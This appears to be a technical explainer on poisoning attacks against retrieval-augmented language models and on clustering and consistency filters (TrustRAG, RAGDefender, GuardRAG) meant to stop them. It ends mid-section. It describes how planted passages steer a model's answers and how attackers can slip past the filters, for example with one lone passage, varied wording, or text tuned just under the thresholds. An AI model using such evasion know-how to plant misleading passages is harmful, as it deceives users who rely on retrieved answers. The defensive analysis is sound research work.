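# Clustering and consistency checks against poisoned retrieval results

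## How poisoned passages reach a model and where filters act

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages fetched from a collection of texts before it answers a question. Search engines and chatbots use RAG to supply facts that are newer or more specialised than the model's training data, and to reduce invented answers. Many collections draw on Wikipedia, news sites and the open web, where outsiders can add text. Someone who plants a text there may be able to choose what the model tells other people about a particular question. A text planted for this purpose is called a poisoned passage.

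A clustering filter groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes a group that looks suspicious. A consistency check keeps or drops a text according to how well it agrees with other texts or with the model's internal knowledge (what the model can state from training alone). Both defences work by comparison, so they are limited by the material available to compare. That material depends on how RAG fetches passages and on what an attacker must do to get poisoned ones retrieved.

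### One question, start to finish

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which proposes one of the main defences, opens with an example in which a user asks who runs OpenAI and the planted answer is "Tim Cook", long the head of Apple. The example comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which described the attack that most later defences try to stop.

The work starts before anyone asks anything. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns every passage in the collection into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A database stores these lists. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the retriever scores every stored passage against it. A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings *u* and *v* point the same way:

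$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The retriever then returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. In the default set-up of Zou and colleagues, k is 5 and the collection holds 2,681,468 texts, taken from Wikipedia for a set of search questions called Natural Questions (NQ). The model therefore receives only five of these texts to answer from.

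The system pastes those five passages into a prompt with the question. The prompt in *PoisonedRAG* tells the model to answer from the passages, to be brief, and to say it doesn't know if the answer is not there. It does not warn the model that a passage might be false. If all five passages name Tim Cook, a model that follows these instructions well will answer "Tim Cook".

### What a poisoned passage has to do

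The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* is weak in most respects. He cannot read the collection or query the model, and in the harder version of the test he has no access to the retriever either. He can only add a few texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages. Zou and colleagues write his goal as an optimisation problem. For target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ with chosen wrong answers $R_1,\dots,R_M$, he looks for a set of planted texts $\Gamma$ that maximises

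$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the honest collection, $\mathcal{E}$ picks the top-k passages for a question, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. Two conditions follow from the formula. The retrieval condition requires the poisoned passage to be among the top-k, so its embedding must lie close to the question's. The generation condition requires the passage to influence the model toward the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues make this precise by requiring the model to give that answer when the passage is its only context. They reason that the passage will then also influence the answer when the context includes other passages.

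Their tests measured the two conditions separately, with five texts planted per question. On NQ, texts made only to be retrieved filled all five places in the results and produced the attacker's answer on 3% of questions. Texts written only to argue for the wrong answer took 48% of the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Texts that met both conditions took 96% of the places and succeeded on 97%. Texts can also meet the retrieval condition without being designed for it, because a text about a subject tends to lie near questions about that subject. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage, texts written only to argue for the wrong answer took 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

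An attacker gains by planting several passages. Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that reached the model and measured how often the attack worked:

| Poisoned passages among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO (web search questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

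The model here was PaLM 2, and all the models in the paper date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact values are weak evidence about current systems. The overall pattern in the table matters more for a defence. With one poisoned passage and four clean ones, the attack still succeeded about half the time, so it may still often succeed when a filter removes all but one of the planted passages.

### Why planted passages tend to be alike

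Poisoned passages aimed at the same question must all lie near it in embedding space, which limits how far apart they can be. If two passages each have a cosine similarity of at least *c* with the question, their similarity with each other is at least $2c^2-1$. This bound is 0.62 for *c* = 0.9, but it falls just below zero for *c* = 0.7, where it is no longer useful. Honest passages in the top-k obey the same bound, so nearness to the question cannot distinguish planted passages from honest ones.

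The generation condition does more to make planted passages alike, because each one has to assert the same answer to the same question, while honest passages reach the top-k for many different reasons. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. Two short planted passages both give the number as five. They stand out because the three honest passages cover different subjects: a comedy sketch about the show, the effect of pepper spray on the cornea ("OC" is also an abbreviation for the active ingredient), and the rules on labelling such sprays. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the similarity to how the planted passages were written, since in the attacks they studied a language model produced all of those for a given question by the same process. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo base another defence, RAGDefender,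 on the same observation that passages carrying the planted answer form a dense cluster.

Planted texts are similar in meaning but not identical in wording. When Zou and colleagues deleted every exact duplicate from the poisoned collection, the attack's success did not change, because no two planted texts matched word for word. Filters therefore use embeddings, which can capture the similarity between paraphrases.

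An attacker does not have to plant a group of similar passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one poisoned text per question, so that text has no other poisoned text to resemble.

### Counting attacks and successes

The poison rate, as Zhou and colleagues use it, is the number of poisoned passages injected per question divided by k, the number of passages the system retrieves. With k = 5, four injected passages make a poison rate of 80%. The share of poisoned passages in the prompt can be lower, because the retriever may not retrieve every injected passage.

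The poisoned share of retrieved passages can be far below the poison rate. When Zhou and colleagues varied the style and content of the planted passages and injected five per question, a poison rate of 100%, poisoned text made up 87.6% of the retrieved passages on HotpotQA but only 29.2% on NQ (about one and a half passages out of five) and 20.2% on MS-MARCO. They call this measure the real poisoned rate and define it as the share of injected passages that the retriever returns, but their numbers behave like the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned. For passages that the retriever almost always finds, the value falls from 78.0 to 59.0 to 39.8 as the poison rate goes from 80% to 60% to 40%, whereas the share of injected passages returned would stay near 100%. The two definitions give the same value at a poison rate of 100%.

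Two figures reported by Zhou and colleagues are hard to reconcile. They state that their experiments use a version of the planted passages that made up 10.8% of what the retriever returned when one was injected per NQ question. At that rate, the model would see the planted passage on about 54% of questions. Yet they report that an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer on 73% of NQ questions at that setting. Unless the model often gave that answer without seeing the planted passage, the two figures probably come from different sets of planted passages, so comparisons between the undefended and defended systems call for some caution.

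Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the retriever returns every poisoned passage and ranks them all at the top, along with at least one unpoisoned passage. This is a hard case for an undefended model, but it is easier than it looks for a clustering filter because the whole group of poisoned passages is there to detect.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the planted answer appears as a string in the model's reply. For GPT-4 on NQ, this test gave an ASR of 97%, while their own reading of the replies gave 92%. In one reply where the two methods disagreed, the model named John Williams as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer, Andrew Lloyd Webber.

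Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, with or without an attack. Accuracy and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a system may also refuse or make a mistake of its own. In one of the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o with a voting defence gave the attacker's answer on 61% of NQ questions, the right answer on 1%, and neither on the remaining 38%. In one of their results without a defence, accuracy is 27% and ASR is 81%. These add up to 108%, so either some replies counted as both or there is a misprint. Evaluating a defence requires both numbers, since a system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero but is useless. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the goal as the lowest ASR achievable while accuracy stays above a chosen minimum.

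### Before the answer, or before storage

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, divide the pipeline into eight steps and locate tampering with the collection at the third, where the system embeds documents and stores them. A defender can intervene there. The other opening comes later, after the retriever has chosen the top-k and before the system joins them to the question in a prompt. Both TrustRAG, whose first stage clusters the retrieved passages, and RAGDefender sit at this later point. (The abstract of *TrustRAG* speaks of filtering content "before it is retrieved for generation", but the filter takes the retrieved passages as its input.)

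A filter at retrieval time has all the inputs needed for a comparison, namely the question, the k retrieved passages, and a model that can try to answer without them. However, it has to run again for every question, and the poisoned passage stays in the collection unless someone acts on the filter's findings.

Screening passages when they are stored could protect every later question with one check per entry, but at that point neither the question nor the other passages that will be retrieved with the entry are known. The first "Tim Cook" passage to arrive has no similar planted passages in the collection to match. Later ones do, but a news archive also contains many honest articles that closely resemble one another, and without the question it is hard to tell which resemblance matters. Checking a stored text against the model's own knowledge is similarly hard because the text may contain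 dozens of claims, and nothing marks the one the attacker cares about. Ordinary use is also unlikely to expose a planted passage, because it is rarely retrieved for other questions. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 other questions to a poisoned collection, planted passages were retrieved for 0.3% of them in the test where the attacker had no access to the retriever.

A filter at storage can use only the text and its provenance, the record of where it came from and who could have written it. The text alone has not been much help. Operators could remove exact duplicates at storage, since this doesn't require a question, but doing so caught nothing. They could also run a perplexity test there to look for clumsy forgeries by measuring how improbable a language model finds each text. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch most planted passages also flagged a large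 fraction of the legitimate ones. The same choice of where to filter arises with memory records, the entries that an assistant stores in one session and may retrieve in a later one.

Retrieval-time filters use one or more of three signals. Similarity within a group measures how much closer together some of the retrieved passages are than honest passages on the question normally would be. Agreement between passages measures how far they support the same answer, whatever their wording. Agreement with the model's own knowledge measures how well a passage matches the answer the model gives without any passages, which for the question about OpenAI would be Sam Altman.

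## Clustering retrieved passages: the first stage of TrustRAG

TrustRAG starts with one of the three signals, similarity within a group. Its first stage, which Zhou and colleagues call Clean Retrieval, splits the retrieved passages into two groups and removes a group if its members are too similar to one another. This stage needs no training and doesn't use a language model to read the passages. A second stage compares the remaining passages with the language model's own knowledge.

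### Splitting the passages into two groups

The filter first turns each retrieved passage into an embedding. In a later version of their paper, for a 2026 workshop, Zhou and colleagues name the encoder as SimCSE, a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They don't use SimCSE as a retriever in their tests, so the filter has to embed the passages again instead of reusing the embeddings stored in the database.

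K-means then divides the embeddings. It is a standard algorithm for sorting points into a fixed number of groups, here two. (The K counts groups and has nothing to do with the k in top-k.) The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns every point to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats the assignment and the move until no point changes group. No round can increase the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres:

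$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two groups and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their centres. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so a small sum means high cosine similarity within the groups.

Two dimensions are enough to show the procedure, although real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose each passage is a point on a unit circle. Three poisoned passages lie at 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and two honest ones at 50 and 90. If the algorithm starts with centres at 10 and 50 degrees, the passages at 12 and 14 join the first centre and the passage at 90 joins the second. The centres then move to the averages of their groups, which lie in the directions of 12 and 70 degrees. Every passage is still nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops. The sum of squared distances from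 the passages to their centres is 0.24. Moving the honest passage at 50 degrees into the poisoned group would raise it to 0.32.

K-means splits the retrieved passages into two groups even when all of them are clean or all are poisoned. The split by itself is therefore not evidence of an attack, and the filter has to examine each group before it removes anything.

Zhou and colleagues chose two groups because more would split up the honest passages and require further rules to recombine them. Two groups also suit the tight cluster they expect poisoned passages to form. They argue for that cluster partly on geometric grounds, by modeling an attacker who starts from a draft and can edit it only if its embedding stays within a small distance ε of the draft's. If the embeddings of two drafts are δ apart, those of the finished passages are at most δ + 2ε apart, so similar drafts lead to similar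 passages. This bound applies only to attackers who keep to the constraint, which the collection does not enforce.

TrustRAG illustrates the expected pattern by plotting the passages retrieved for one NQ question, with one to five poisoned passages among them. With more than two poisoned passages, a distinct cluster appeared. A single poisoned passage mixed in with the clean ones, as the project page by Zhou and colleagues also notes.

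### Similarity and word overlap within a group

The filter next measures how similar the members of each group are. In the circle example, the mean cosine similarity between the three poisoned passages is about 0.999, while the two honest ones have a similarity of 0.77. TrustRAG's cosine threshold of 0.85 lies between these values, so similarity alone would identify the poisoned group.

The cosine threshold alone is not enough when only one passage is poisoned. If that passage is at 10 degrees and four honest ones are at 25, 70, 95 and 120, k-means pairs the poisoned passage with the honest one at 25 degrees. Their similarity is 0.97, while the other three passages have a mean similarity of 0.82. A filter that used only the cosine threshold would remove the pair, losing an honest passage along with the poisoned one. If two honest passages had formed the closest pair, the filter would have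 removed them and kept the poisoned passage.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added a check on wording. ROUGE-L is a measure from 2004 that researchers use mainly to score automatic summaries against human ones. It looks for the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the version that weighs both texts equally, the score is

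$$\text{ROUGE-L}(X,Y)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{|X|+|Y|}$$

where LCS is the number of words in that list and |X| and |Y| are the lengths of the texts in words. Take the sentences "The series ran for five seasons" and "In all, the show ran for five full seasons". They share the words *the, ran, for, five, seasons* in that order, so the score is 10/15, or 0.67. The first sentence and "Pepper spray irritates the eye" share only *the*, which gives 2/11, or 0.18. TrustRAG's threshold is 0.25.

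Zhou and colleagues found that ROUGE-L scores differed clearly between poisoned, honest and mixed pairs of passages. Mixed pairs scored lower than entirely poisoned groups. A poisoned and an honest passage on the same subject may therefore have similar embeddings but tend to share little wording. For the pair at 10 and 25 degrees, low word overlap would lead the filter to keep both passages and leave the decision to stage 2. Zhou and colleagues call this check "n-gram preservation", although an n-gram is an unbroken run of words and ROUGE-L allows gaps.

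### The rule for removing a group

The paper gives both thresholds and describes several cases, but it does not state the rule that combines the thresholds. The project page is no clearer, because it places the two similarity measures in the second stage, unlike the paper. The page links to the released code, where anyone rebuilding the filter can find the exact rule.

Judging by the description and results, a group probably has to exceed both thresholds to be removed. High cosine similarity alone cannot be enough, because the filter is meant to spare mixed pairs that have similar embeddings but different wording.

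The filter must also be able to remove both groups at once. When all five retrieved passages are poisoned, K-means still splits them in two, so removing only one group would leave at least one poisoned passage. But in a test with five poisoned passages injected per NQ question, poisoned text made up 95.8% of the retrieved passages before stage 1 and 1.0% after it. Judging from these published results, the filter most likely removes every group whose members exceed 0.85 in cosine similarity and 0.25 in ROUGE-L. This rule doesn't cover a group of one, which has no pairs to measure. K-means will sometimes split off a single passage from five poisoned ones, so the code presumably handles this case.

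If passages do have to exceed both thresholds to be removed, poisoned passages can survive by falling below either one. Passages that assert the same wrong answer in very different words would pass the ROUGE-L check even if their embeddings were close together.

### Detection scores

Zhou and colleagues measured how well stage 1 identifies poisoned passages with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of removed passages that were in fact poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned passages that the filter removed. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. They also reported the share of honest passages that the filter kept. The following results are for NQ with BGE, another encoder, and compare the filter with and without the ROUGE-L check:

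| Poison rate | F1 with ROUGE-L | F1 without | Honest passages kept with ROUGE-L | Honest passages kept without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| 80% | 90.8 | 85.0 | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 96.9 | 86.7 | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| 40% | 89.5 | 79.9 | 91.0% | 80.7% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 27.5 | 86.3% | 51.5% |

Stage 1 finds most of the poisoned passages when there are two or more, but almost none when there is only one. Assuming that exactly one of the five passages is poisoned, an F1 of 3.0 with 86.3% of honest passages kept means stage 1 removed the poisoned passage on roughly 2% of questions.

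Zhou and colleagues present this as a deliberate choice. At a poison rate of 20%, stage 1 is supposed to keep the honest passages so that stage 2 has material to work with. The scores without ROUGE-L support that choice, even though F1 is much higher without the check (27.5 versus 3.0). By the same calculation, the filter without ROUGE-L removed the poisoned passage on about 47% of questions but also removed 48.5% of the honest passages, which is no better than tossing a coin for each passage. Adding the ROUGE-L check therefore lost very little real detection and saved about a third of the honest passages, but it left stage 1 with practically no protection of its own against a single poisoned passage.

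The ROUGE-L check also improves detection at higher poison rates, which is surprising because its stated purpose is to preserve honest text. At a 100% poison rate there is little or no honest text to preserve, yet F1 still rises from 93.8 to 98.1, and from 52.0 to 97.2 with BERT, an older encoder from 2018. A check that only blocked removals could not have this effect. Zhou and colleagues describe the filter without ROUGE-L as removing the group with the higher similarity, which would leave the other group in place even if it was also poisoned. The version with ROUGE-L seems to judge each group separately, so the comparison probably measures both this change of rule and the effect of word overlap.

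The choice of encoder matters less than the number of poisoned passages. At a poison rate of 40% on NQ, F1 was 77.8 with BERT, 84.9 with SimCSE and 89.5 with BGE. BGE scored higher than SimCSE at poison rates of 60% and 40% on all three question sets, although Zhou and colleagues write that finer-grained encoders such as SimCSE consistently do best.

The set of questions makes a larger difference. With BGE at a poison rate of 40%, F1 was 90.2 on HotpotQA and 73.4 on MS-MARCO. In the MS-MARCO test, the filter also removed nearly a third of the unpoisoned passages. This is probably because MS-MARCO draws on web pages, and several unpoisoned pages may answer a common search question in similar words. Stage 1 cannot distinguish these passages from an attack, since both form a tight group with overlapping text.

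Changing the thresholds had little effect in these tests. Zhou and colleagues tried cosine thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 with ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. F1 varied by at most 1.3% and the share of clean passages kept by at most 1.8%. This suggests that few groups fell close to either threshold. These results are weaker evidence about adaptive attacks, because an attacker who knew the thresholds could try to write passages that score just below them.

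### Answers after stage 1 alone

Detection scores do not show how often the model still gives the attacker's answer. For that, Zhou and colleagues ran the system with stage 1 and without stage 2. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ:

| Poison rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, stage 1 only | Accuracy, stage 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 67% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 51% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 56% |
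| 40% | 93% | 2% | 62% |
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 43% |

For poison rates of 40% and above, this is a large effect from a filter that takes little compute. At 100%, however, if stage 1 removes nearly everything the retriever found, the model has to answer largely from its own knowledge. The same model answered 70% of NQ questions correctly with no passages, which is close to the 67% in the table. In this setting the filter mainly turns a poisoned RAG system back into an ordinary language model, which works well only for questions the model can answer by itself.

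With one poisoned passage, half of the attacks still succeeded. The full system cut this to 9%, and most of that protection comes from stage 2.

Even the fall in ASR from 73% to 50% is probably not due to the filter. It removes the poisoned passage on about 2% of questions, so removal cannot explain a 23-point drop. The undefended and defended figures may come from different sets of poisoned passages.

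Results for other models suggest that stage 1 does little or nothing against a single poisoned passage. On MS-MARCO, the ASR for GPT-4o was 24% with and without stage 1. For Mistral Nemo, a small open model, the ASR went from 43% to 44%.

Stage 1 can also make an attack more likely to succeed. Zhou and colleagues tested adversarial decoding, which produces readable poisoned text, with one poisoned passage per question. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on 28% of NQ questions with stage 1 and 23% without it. For Mistral Nemo on MS-MARCO, the ASR was 47% with stage 1 and 39% without it. This may be because stage 1, judging by the detection scores, almost always keeps a lone poisoned passage but sometimes removes honest ones, leaving fewer to counter it. Differences of about five points could be chance, since the whole-number percentages suggest that each test used about 100 questions.

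### Four poisoned passages and one honest one

The ASR of 19% at a poison rate of 80% is unusually high, because the filter did much better with one more or one fewer poisoned passage. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions, a rate of 19% has a standard error of about four points, and the same rise appears for all three models on all three sets of questions. The models probably read the same filtered passages, so these nine results are closer to three independent ones. Stage-1-only ASR was between 11% and 19% at a poison rate of 80%, and between 2% and 8% at 60% and 100%.

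Zhou and colleagues do not explain the rise. One possible explanation, inferred from how K-means works, is that the only honest passage can keep a poisoned one from being removed. Suppose the four poisoned passages lie at 10, 12, 14 and 35 degrees on the circle and the honest one at 50. K-means groups the first three together and pairs the passage at 35 degrees with the honest one. The filter removes the group of three but keeps the pair, because a poisoned and an honest passage share little wording. The model then receives one of each. This cannot happen when all five passages are poisoned. It can happen with three poisoned passages and two honest ones, but there are fewer poisoned passages that might be grouped with honest ones, and one that was would usually be outnumbered.

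The detection scores give this idea some support. If the number of poisoned passages among the five matches the poison rate, the BGE scores on NQ imply that stage 1 missed about 15% of poisoned passages at a poison rate of 80%, compared with 4% at 100% and 2% at 60%. The SimCSE scores imply that it missed 12%, 5% and 6% at the same poison rates, but also 14% at a poison rate of 40%, where the ASR was only 2%. The number of surviving passages therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless the detection scores and the ASR come from different poisoned passages.

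Direct measurements of the poisoned passages left after stage 1 are also mixed. Zhou and colleagues measured two versions of these passages, one of which the retriever found more easily. On HotpotQA, the harder-to-find version made up 6.0% of the passages after filtering at a poison rate of 80%, but only 1.0% at both 100% and 60%, as the sheltering explanation predicts. The pattern is absent on NQ, where the ASR rose most sharply. At 80%, none of the easier-to-find version remained, and the harder-to-find version made up 8.0%, between 10.0% at 100% and 7.0% at 60%.

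The low accuracy at a poison rate of 80% may have a separate cause. Even when stage 1 works perfectly, it leaves the model a single honest passage, and Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved passages do not directly contain the answer. A model told to answer from its passages may do worse with one irrelevant passage than with none, which would fit the drop in accuracy from 67% at a poison rate of 100% to 51% at 80%. It would not explain why the model gives the attacker's answer more often, since an irrelevant honest passage does not contain that answer. Testing the sheltering explanation would require rerunning the filter at a poison rate of 80% and checking, for each successful attack, whether a poisoned passage had survived beside the honest one.

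## Choosing which group to remove: RAGDefender, GuardRAG and SeCon-RAG

A clustering algorithm sorts passages into groups but doesn't identify which group is poisoned. TrustRAG uses fixed limits on similarity and word overlap to decide. RAGDefender (Kim and colleagues, November 2025) counts how many passages share the most prominent words to decide whether the larger or smaller group is suspect. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores each group of three or more passages and removes the one with the highest score. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) clusters the whole collection before retrieval and adds a check by a language model.

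### Hierarchical clustering

RAGDefender and GuardRAG replace k-means with agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with each passage in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. RAGDefender stops merging when two groups remain, while GuardRAG stops when the closest groups are farther apart than a set distance.

The result depends on how the algorithm measures the distance between groups. Take again the five passages on a circle, with poisoned ones at 10, 12 and 14 degrees and honest ones at 50 and 90. The three poisoned passages merge first. Average linkage, which uses the mean distance between the members of two groups, then adds the honest passage at 50 degrees to the poisoned group, because it is 0.65 from them on average and 0.68 from the other honest passage. Ward's rule pairs the two honest passages instead, because it chooses the merger that least increases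 the sum of squared distances, which k-means also tries to minimize. Kim and colleagues don't name their rule, but Ward's is the default in scikit-learn, the library they used. GuardRAG uses average linkage, but stopping the mergers at a set distance can keep the passage at 50 degrees out of the poisoned group.

Kim and colleagues compared clustering algorithms on NQ with four poisoned passages for every clean one. Averaged over six models, the attack success rate was 6% with hierarchical clustering and 16% with k-means, which works best when groups are round. It was 44% with DBSCAN, which groups passages in dense regions and can leave others ungrouped.

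### Counting shared words in RAGDefender

RAGDefender first estimates how many retrieved passages are poisoned and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, the estimate combines the two clusters with a count of shared words.

To choose the words, the filter uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), an old measure from keyword search. A word scores high in a passage if it occurs often there and in few other passages. The textbook version for a word *t* in a passage *r* is

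$$\text{tf-idf}(t,r)=\text{tf}(t,r)\cdot\log\frac{n}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where tf is how often the word occurs in the passage, *n* is the number of retrieved passages, and df is how many of them contain the word. In this version, a word that occurs in every passage scores zero. RAGDefender must use a variant that gives such words some weight, because in an example from Kim and colleagues "France" scores 0.2453 although all five passages contain it.

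The filter takes the *m* highest-scoring words $t_1,\dots,t_m$ (five in the main tests) and counts the passages that contain more than half of them:

$$N_{\text{TF-IDF}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}(t_j\in r_i)>\frac{m}{2}\Big)$$

If $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller cluster, the estimated number of poisoned passages is

$$N_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{TF-IDF}}\le n/2\\ n-n_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

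The reasoning is that poisoned passages share key words. If most passages contain those words, the larger cluster is probably the poisoned one.

Suppose the five passages on the circle split into groups of three and two, and only the three poisoned ones contain at least three of the five top words. The count is 3, which is more than 2.5, so the estimate is 5 − 2 = 3.

RAGDefender then ranks individual passages. It selects the most similar pairs among all the retrieved passages, as many as $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages could form among themselves, with a minimum of one:

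$$N_{\text{pairs}}=\max\Big(1,\tbinom{N_{\text{adv}}}{2}\Big)$$

Each passage receives a score from the selected pairs $\mathcal{P}$ it belongs to:

$$f_i=\sum_{(r_i,r_j)\in\mathcal{P}}\text{sgn}(\text{sim}(r_i,r_j))\,\lvert\text{sim}(r_i,r_j)\rvert^{2}$$

The sign function keeps negative similarities negative after squaring. The filter removes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages with the highest scores. In the circle example, an estimate of 3 gives three pairs, all between poisoned passages. The poisoned passages score about 1.99, 2.00 and 1.99, and the honest ones score 0, so the filter removes the three poisoned passages.

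The ranking can correct a cluster that has about the right size but the wrong members. In a test by Kim and colleagues with six poisoned passages for every honest one, average ASR was 34% with the grouping alone, 52% with the ranking alone (using a fixed estimate that half the passages were poisoned), and 5% with both.

But the estimate can change abruptly. If one of the three poisoned passages used different words, the count and the estimate would both drop to two, and a poisoned passage would remain. When one cluster contains four passages and the other contains one, the same small change in wording moves the estimate from four to one.

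### What the count does to clean results

RAGDefender applies the same formulas whether or not anyone has planted a passage. Splitting the passages in two always puts at least one in the smaller cluster, so $n_{\min}$ and $N_{\text{adv}}$ are at least 1, and RAGDefender removes at least one passage from every single-passage question. If the estimate is exactly 1, the ranking uses only the most similar pair. Both passages in that pair have the same score, and the formulas don't specify which one to remove.

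The loss is larger if the honest passages share key words, because the estimate is then at least half of everything retrieved. In the example from Kim and colleagues, the question is about the capital of France, and four poisoned passages give Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice as answers. The top three words are "capital", "France" and "city", which describe the topic rather than the planted answers. The only honest passage has a low count because it calls Paris "the heart of France" and never uses "capital".

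If the four poisoned passages were replaced with honest ones stating that Paris is the capital city of France, they would contain the same key words, so the count would still be 4. If the clustering separated them from the fifth passage, the estimate would also be 4, and the ranking would select these four because they are the most alike. The model would be left with the one passage that doesn't answer the question.

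Kim and colleagues measured only small losses on clean questions. But in their NQ tests, only one of the five legitimate passages contains the answer, so those passages are unlikely to repeat one another. Pages from the open web, like those in MS-MARCO, could repeat one another more often.

### Questions that need several passages

Some questions require facts from more than one passage. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues give the example of which university the director of *The Dark Knight* attended. Answering it takes one passage that identifies Christopher Nolan as the director and another that gives his university. The unpoisoned passages for such questions cover different subjects, so clustering may group some of them with the poisoned ones.

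For these questions, RAGDefender estimates the number of poisoned passages from how close each passage is to all the others. It computes two concentration scores for each passage, the mean and the median of its similarities with the rest:

$$s_i^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\text{sim}(r_i,r_j),\qquad s_i^{\text{med}}=\underset{j\ne i}{\text{median}}\;\text{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

A passage counts toward the estimate if its mean exceeds the average of all the means and its median exceeds the median of all the medians. The ranking by similar pairs then proceeds as before. This branch leaves a clean set intact only if no passage exceeds both limits. Some passages will usually exceed them, because the limits are calculated from the same set.

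The printed formula underestimates the number of poisoned passages when they are the majority. No more than half of a set of numbers can exceed their median, so the estimate can't be more than half of the passages. The HotpotQA tests with six poisoned passages for every honest one used twelve poisoned and two honest passages. The filter could remove at most seven, leaving at least five poisoned ones. This is hard to reconcile with the average ASR of 11% that Kim and colleagues report for this setting.

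The slides suggest an explanation in an example with four passages, whose medians are 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.16. The median of these is 0.15, so the printed formula could mark only the last passage. The slides mark two, because they use a limit of 0.10, apparently the median of all the pairwise similarities. This version can mark more than half of the passages, and the tests probably used it.

A live system would also have to choose a branch for each question. Kim and colleagues choose it by data set, using clustering for NQ and MS-MARCO and concentration scores for HotpotQA. In their appendix, they mention a gap in the passages' similarity to the question as a reason to choose clustering, but they give no cut-off.

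### How well RAGDefender worked

Kim and colleagues tested three attacks on GPT-4o, using NQ questions and four poisoned passages for every honest one. The attacks were PoisonedRAG, one that adds typing errors to passages, and one that plants misleading text from a language model. RAGDefender held ASR to 3% against all three, with accuracy between 73% and 75%. RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately before combining the answers, had an ASR between 54% and 84%.

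The defence often did better when more of the passages were poisoned. On NQ, average ASR over six models fell from 10% with equal numbers of poisoned and honest passages to 5% when poisoned passages outnumbered honest ones six to one. This fits the method, because a large poisoned majority makes the suspect cluster easier to identify. On MS-MARCO, however, ASR rose from 7% to 12%.

The filter kept ASR low even though it missed some poisoned passages and removed some honest ones. In one NQ test with 20 poisoned and five honest passages, it detected 94% of the poisoned ones but estimated 21.4 poisoned passages on average. If the 94% is the share of poisoned passages removed, the filter removed about 19 poisoned passages and two or three honest ones, which is about half of the honest text. That would leave roughly two honest passages for each poisoned one, compared with four poisoned for each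 honest one before filtering.

Results also varied between RAG systems. In a test with Llama 7B and six poisoned passages for every honest one, RAGDefender reduced average ASR from 64% to 13% in Self-RAG, which trains the model to judge what it retrieves. In BlendedRAG, which combines embeddings with keyword search, average ASR fell only from 90% to 62%, and on MS-MARCO it remained at 78%. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. These figures suggest that a defense that works on retrieved passages needs testing in each RAG system, even though it should be easy to add to any of them.

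### A threshold for each question in GuardRAG

GuardRAG first retrieves ten passages instead of five, then drops any passage whose cosine similarity with a higher-ranked one is at least 0.98. The extra passages leave the model more unpoisoned text after filtering, and removing near-duplicates keeps several copies of one legitimate article from looking like an attack.

The filter next sets a distance at which clustering should stop. It measures the distance δ from each passage to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. Poisoned passages should have close neighbours and other passages more distant ones, with a gap between them. Jiao and colleagues place the threshold in the middle of the largest gap:

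$$\tau=\frac{\delta_{(j^*)}+\delta_{(j^*+1)}}{2},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j\big(\delta_{(j+1)}-\delta_{(j)}\big)$$

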